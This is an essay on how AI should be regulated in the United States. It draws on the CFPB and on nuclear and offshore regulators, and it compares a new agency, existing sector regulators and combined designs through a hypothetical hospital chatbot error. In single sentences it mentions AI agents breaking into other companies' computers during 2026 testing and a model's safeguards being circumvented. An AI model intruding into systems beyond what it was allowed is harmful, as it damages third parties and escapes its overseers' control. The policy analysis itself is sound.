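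The bureau was slower to catch one of the biggest scandals of its early years. Staff at Wells Fargo opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. The OCC, which also supervised the bank, knew of 700 whistleblower complaints in 2010 but did not follow them up properly. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales pressure in 2013, when the CFPB was barely two years old, and the city of Los Angeles sued in 2015. The two regulators did not fine the bank until September 2016, when the CFPB imposed a $100 million penalty and the OCC one of $35 million. Having two federal supervisors did not lead to early detection, though one of them was still new.

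Since 2025 the bureau's largest problem has been survival. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most of their work. The administration tried to dismiss up to 90 percent of them, but a judge blocked the plan in March. That summer Congress nearly halved the maximum amount the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve. In 2026 the administration proposed cutting about two-thirds of the staff instead, and in June an appeals court barred it from making those cuts immediately, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog staff* (2026).

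In July the CFPB and its union agreed to suspend the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). The nominee, Brian Johnson, said he had an "open mind" about staffing (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*). In September the Senate Banking Committee approved him on a party-line vote (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*).

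Because Congress created the bureau and gave it duties by law, opponents of the layoffs could go to court to enforce those duties. The US centre that tests AI models has no such protection. A court can stop dismissals, but it can't make a director open investigations. Funding from the Federal Reserve protected the bureau from hostile budget committees for years, but did little to protect it from its own acting director.

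Banks, payday lenders and many Republicans had opposed the bureau from the start, so capture doesn't seem to be the main explanation for its contraction. A regulator that an industry dislikes may be strict, but it has fewer powerful defenders when the government changes. The older bank supervisors are safer in this respect because banks need them for licences and deposit insurance.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

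The NRC can list every reactor it oversees, and the Interior Department oversees nearly 1,300 offshore structures. A regulator of frontier models would also have a short list. But hospitals, banks, employers and armies all use AI, and no agency could know all those fields as well as the NRC knows reactors. The CFPB is a closer match for a regulator of all AI uses, since it looks for one kind of harm in many kinds of company, though only in finance.

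This also makes capture hard to predict. A body that dealt only with the leading AI developers would resemble a single-industry regulator. If it also heard regularly from hospitals and banks that had bought unreliable models, their complaints would push against the developers' influence. People who live near a nuclear plant can put similar pressure on its regulator, but AI's customers are often large companies with their own lawyers and engineers.

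AI also changes faster. Reactors run for decades, so the lesson from Davis-Besse in 1977 still applied to Three Mile Island 18 months later. After 18 months, an investigator's findings about an AI model might no longer apply to its successors. But a developer can correct a model on its own servers for every user at once, whereas nuclear companies have to repair valves plant by plant. Slow procedures like those the GAO found at BSEE would probably do more harm in AI, but a quick regulator could achieve more.

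The new American regulators mostly started with people who already did the work. *Paths to an AI Agency* (Kelly, 2024) found that US agencies tend to form from existing units, often after a crisis. Governments had few AI testers to transfer, so a new AI body must recruit most of its own. It avoids inheriting the habits of an agency like the Atomic Energy Commission, but it also lacks experienced inspectors.

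Biber's theory may apply more strongly to AI than to reactors or rigs. A meltdown is obvious, but a biased hiring tool or a missed tumour may never be discovered, so an agency could neglect such failures for years without anyone noticing. Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, studied British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They caution that these fields are imperfect comparisons for AI, but they found that giving regulators extra goals such as innovation or competitiveness can compromise safety. The EU AI Office also promotes European AI, which creates a milder version of the conflict that led Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission.

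All three reorganisations followed failures or public criticism. Disasters are rare, so a regulator's record is likely to look better for some years after a disaster, whatever the government changes. Because the government split up the Minerals Management Service, no one can observe how it would have performed if left intact.

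## The arguments for a new AI agency, for existing regulators and for combining them

One of the best-known proposals for an American AI agency used the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as its model when the bureau was still young and growing. Opponents wanted to leave AI to each industry's existing regulators. Others wanted to support those regulators with a central team of experts. All three positions won new supporters in 2026.

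Suppose a hospital offers discharged patients a chatbot that a small software company built on another company's general-purpose model. A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot says yes without asking about her other medicines. Taking the two drugs together makes serious bleeding more likely, and within days she is back in hospital.

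### The case for a new agency

Around 2010 the US car safety regulator lacked the expertise to find out whether faulty software was making Toyotas accelerate unexpectedly. It turned to NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in February 2011. The legal scholar Ryan Calo opened his Brookings paper *The case for a federal robotics commission* (2014) with this episode. He also described Nevada's first law on driverless cars, which defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with crash avoidance systems. The state had to replace the definition. Calo thought a small commission of engineers and lawyers could prevent such mistakes by advising agencies, legislators and courts. He didn't want it to enforce anything, at least at first.

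In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that would approve the most complex and dangerous algorithms before sale. He argued that one agency could attract better experts than ten agencies or fifty states. He also warned that if the same algorithm steered both a car and a drone, two regulators could treat it differently or fail to share what they had learned. He borrowed another argument from the campaign for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Bank supervisors had the power to protect consumers but little motivation to do so, while the Federal Trade Commission had the motivation but not enough power.

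Tutt answered sceptics with the FDA's history. In 1937 a company mixed a medicine with a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing its toxicity. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and a year later Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale. The comparison with AI is imperfect. A basic toxicity test would have shown that the medicine was poisonous, but no single test covers everything a patient might ask a chatbot, and even the long testing of Fable 5 missed a way around its safeguards.

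Both papers predate ChatGPT. In 2023 Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made a similar case in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*. He argued that separate decisions by sector regulators don't add up to a national policy. The agency he proposed would identify a risk, ask industry experts to help write a code of conduct, and penalise companies that broke it. American Banker's *How would new regulations on advanced AI affect banks* reported that Senator Mazie Hirono objected at a Senate hearing that May to regulating AI only by its use, because the same general-purpose model can tell a joke or help with an election misinformation scheme.

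The most recent arguments for a new agency put more weight on the gaps between existing bodies. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, notes that testing institutes can't order a recall and that sector regulators see only part of the problem. He wants an agency between them, with a mission like the FDA's and an administrative design like the CFPB's. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare applying old laws to new technology to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline. Both save time at first but make later work harder. They think Congress should now rebuild the foundations of regulation and create an expert agency.

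The best-supported claim is that general-purpose models belong to no sector. The FDA can question the company that built a chatbot, but it depends on the developer of the underlying model to volunteer information. The Commerce Department had to stretch export law to get Fable 5 withdrawn.

The case for pooling experts is weaker. The UK institute and the EU AI Office both work only on AI, but strict hiring rules held the Office back. Moving experts to a new agency also takes them away from their old one. If the FDA's remaining algorithm testers left for an AI agency, the FDA would be less able to judge the hospital's chatbot.

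Harms do fall between jurisdictions, but a new agency would not always prevent this. An agency was already responsible for New York City's hiring law, but it rarely looked for violations. The CFPB's troubles since 2025 have also made it a less attractive model than it was when Tutt wrote.

### The case for existing regulators

Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, gave the best-known version of this argument, which she called "precision regulation", at the same 2023 hearing. In an article for The Hill, *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, she argued that the dangers of AI arise where it affects people, so rules should apply to particular uses. The Federal Railroad Administration already understands railways, while a new AI agency would have to learn about them from scratch. She wanted Congress to focus on "making every agency an AI agency".

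In her written answers to senators, published as *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), Montgomery proposed stricter rules for riskier uses, including impact assessments, and a requirement that companies disclose when consumers are dealing with AI. Agencies would enforce these rules, and individuals would get no new right to sue. She thought the courts could settle most liability questions under existing common law. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, so rules aimed at the companies that put AI in front of the public would suit it. IBM's interest is a reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it.

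A Federalist Society commentary from the same year accepts that all AI shares some technical knowledge. But it argues that deciding whether and how to restrict each use is harder, and that the people who can do this for medicine, policing or music already work in different agencies. In its view, a regulator of every use would govern the whole economy and become a "shadow legislator". It also warns of regulatory capture, because today's leading developers could help write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

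In *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, MacCarthy (2023) supported a new regulator for social media, search engines, online marketplaces, app stores and advertising technology. It would oversee AI within those industries, as any sector regulator would, but not the developers of general-purpose models. He left open whether another agency should oversee those developers. He reported the view of the economist Anton Korinek and others that such an agency would need great skill in machine learning but little knowledge of particular businesses.

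In March, the Trump White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards and not to create a federal rulemaking body for AI. The R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, endorsed this approach in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. In November, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argued that the likelihood of a presidential veto gives the new Congress a reason to choose lighter rules.

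NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* criticizes the March plan because no sector regulator would set binding limits for general-purpose models. Under the plan, the industry's own standards would be the only protection against help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or models that behave uncontrollably. By July the administration was itself considering a new watchdog for such models, according to Claims Journal (2026).

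Examples from banking and medicine support the premise that harm depends on how a model is used. Silicon Valley Bank's model failed because of a mistaken assumption about the bank's customers, and a pharmacist would spot the chatbot's error faster than a machine learning engineer would. However, the agents that broke into other companies' computers in the summer of 2026 did so during testing, before anyone had used those models in a product, and no sector regulator was responsible for them.

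Existing regulators also already hold most of the legal powers and have courts to back them up. They can sometimes change behaviour without using those powers or going to court. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that Chile's consumer agency had recommended more openness about AI and that, after some industry resistance, chatbots on Chilean shopping sites began to identify themselves as AI. But a regulator may leave its powers unused, as the OCC did when JPMorgan reported breaching its risk limits.

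The warning about a regulator of the whole economy is a good argument against Tutt's proposal, because he wanted his agency to have the final say on algorithmic safety in every kind of product. It is a much weaker argument against an agency that supervises only AI models, which is mainly what the EU AI Office does.

### Designs that combine the two

Montgomery opposed a central regulator but wanted a central "AI Center of Competence" that would have advised other agencies and helped them keep up with the technology, without regulating anyone. Her proposal resembled the commission Calo had proposed nine years earlier, so the two supposed opponents agreed on much.

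In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, suggested that the federal government could also keep registers of high-risk uses of AI, harmful incidents and audits, according to its *Fact Sheet*. With a shared register, the FDA could see, for example, that chatbots at six hospitals had made the same mistake and all ran on the same model.

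Alex Engler proposed stronger powers for sector regulators in Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation* (2023). The regulators could subpoena data, code and models from companies that build or use decision-making software. They could also set binding standards for a type of software if it could restrict access to things such as health care, credit or jobs, and affected enough people. Engler suggested a threshold of perhaps 500,000 people, or a quarter of a particular group. These powers would fill gaps in existing oversight. For example, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law can't directly pursue a vendor for selling a biased hiring tool.

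Engler rejected a central regulator because human and automated decisions are hard to separate. If a loan officer adjusts a computer's score, a bank supervisor and an AI agency could each claim the case. As automation spread, work would also keep shifting from the bank supervisor to the AI agency. He acknowledged that his own plan had weaknesses, since federal rules take about four years to write, based on the average of sixteen cases the GAO studied, and regulators would still need more experts. He also left out medical devices because the FDA already covers them, so his plan would not help much with the warfarin error.

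Newer designs give the central body a direct role in overseeing models. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would move CAISI out of the standards agency, give it $100 million a year and put it in charge of a scheme in which private auditors check frontier developers. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* supports licensing frontier models on the basis of independent audits. It notes that Illinois has already made annual outside audits of large models compulsory.

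On 14 July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms with authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the plan, independent technical experts would review models, and the industry would pay for their salaries and computing power. That could solve the pay problem at the EU AI Office, but it would make the body depend on the companies it reviews, much as the Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from banks. However, if there were only one such body, developers couldn't switch to a more lenient one.

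*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) favours independent standards and audits for a different reason. Gadinis fears that a government regulator would answer to the White House. That fear is reasonable, since CAISI's staff have reportedly had to brief a White House office informally. But a private body without government backing would struggle to deal with a developer that ignored its findings.

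A central body also helps only if other agencies use it. New York's consumer agency, for example, didn't use the technical help available to it. The AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* lists the relationship with existing agencies among the main questions in designing a new agency. A law could require a sector regulator to consult the central body on certain cases and to explain in writing any decision to reject its advice.

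### Who would deal with the chatbot's error

The patient's bleed has several causes that nobody sees at first. A month earlier, the model's developer had released a new version that gives more direct answers and asks fewer questions. The software company had tested its chatbot on the old version and didn't repeat the tests. The hospital had decided not to connect the chatbot to patients' records, so the chatbot had no information about the warfarin.

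Such a step backwards is plausible, because a newer model can do worse than an older one. Hilbert cites a child safety test of emotional grooming and manipulation on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8 percent and GPT-5.2 90 percent, but the later GPT-5.4 only 77 percent.

The table shows who would probably act in the United States, assuming the new agency has the broad powers Tutt wanted and the central body in the combined design can give orders to model developers but not to hospitals.

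| Step | Existing regulators alone | New agency alone | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | No regulator has to review the change | The agency can demand notice and test the new version | The central body tests it and warns the FDA |
| The company builds the chatbot | The FDA reviews it if it counts as a medical device | The agency reviews it, with medical advice from outside | The FDA reviews it, using the central body's test methods |
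| The hospital sets it up | State health officials and accreditors oversee the hospital | The agency sets rules for hospitals that use AI | Health regulators apply the central body's guidance |
| The patient bleeds | The FDA may get a report if someone suspects the chatbot | The hospital has to know that it should tell the agency | The FDA gets the report and adds it to a shared register |
| Someone has to fix the fault | The FDA can act against the company but has little hold over the developer | The agency can order changes to the model and the chatbot | The FDA deals with the chatbot and the central body with the model |

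All three arrangements could fail when the patient returns to hospital. The doctor treating her bleed may not ask who told her to take ibuprofen. If she mentions the chatbot, the hospital may blame her for not reading a warning on the screen. The software company might argue that it supplies general information rather than a medical device. That would be a weak argument for a product that answers questions about medicines, but it could delay a report for months.

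The developer might not hear about the case at all. The EU already has a combined design, but it still left a gap here. Its AI Act originally covered only systems with a specific purpose, and legislators added general-purpose models later. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that they never adapted the definition of a serious incident, even though the duty of those models' developers to report relies on it. The bleed is serious harm to a person's health, and the chatbot is plainly an AI system, but it is less clear when the developer must treat harm caused by another company's product as an incident involving its own model.

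If the patient sues, the two companies and the hospital can blame one another. The developer can say that it told customers in its terms to test every new version. The software company can say that the developer changed the model and that the hospital refused to connect the records. The hospital can say that it bought a finished product. Hilbert would have a court ask what each of them decided, whether it could have foreseen this kind of harm, and how much it contributed. The software company seems most exposed to liability on those questions, since it knew the chatbot would answer questions about medicines and could have repeated its tests cheaply.

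Montgomery and Hilbert agree that existing law can handle most such cases. Hilbert, who has been an expert witness in lawsuits over social media algorithms, thinks it needs to make fault easier to prove, because the patient can't inspect the model or show which training decision made it ask fewer questions. He suggests that courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, so the company has to show it took adequate care. As a model for dividing the costs, he points to the US law on cleaning up polluted land, under which each contributor is liable for a share.

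The White House's March framework could make it harder to hold the developer responsible. In it, the White House asks Congress to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The framework leaves open whether a hospital's negligence would count as unlawful conduct.

In a combined design, the FDA and the central body might each leave the error to the other, because the FDA sees a fault in the model and the central body sees a medical matter. The risk grows when AI does more than answer questions. If the hospital's software could also order prescriptions and book appointments, more companies and regulators would be involved in each mistake. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act divides monitoring and enforcement in a way that suits agents poorly. One remedy is a rule that the body that receives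 the first report stays responsible until another accepts the case in writing.

### Disagreements about facts and about risks

Some of these disputes are about facts that governments could establish. Nobody knows what share of AI failures begins in the underlying model rather than in the way a company or hospital uses it. If most begin in the model, a regulator can save a great deal of work by going to the developer. A shared register of incidents would help settle this, provided investigators recorded which model and version each product used.

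People also disagree about how often AI does harm. Hilbert cites an analysis of 151 audits, which found that about 8 to 10 percent of algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful. He compares this with the defect rates that led to compulsory federal oversight of food and drugs. But the figure concerns recommendation systems such as those on social media, so it may be a poor guide to how often a hospital chatbot does harm. By the reasoning in the Federalist Society commentary, the comparison is also questionable because auditors have to decide how to weigh safety against privacy or accuracy, which no scientific test can settle.

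People also disagree about which risks deserve the most attention, and better data would not settle that. Engler was mainly concerned with software that affects people's access to jobs, loans, housing and care, areas whose regulators know the field and its laws. People who worry most about biological weapons or loss of control want someone to examine models before release, because no hospital or employer could prevent those harms. The Federalist Society commentary puts more weight on the useful products that slow approvals might delay or prevent.

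A government could pay for both kinds of oversight, but they would compete for the same experts. If it could hire 50 more, it could assign them all to testing frontier models or divide them among the agencies responsible for medicine, banking and employment. Hilbert argues that rare disasters can justify expensive precautions. He notes that the United States had dozens of aircraft hijackings a year before it began screening all passengers in 1973, and almost none afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because people testing frontier models often don't know in advance what they are looking for, whereas airport staff could recognise a gun.
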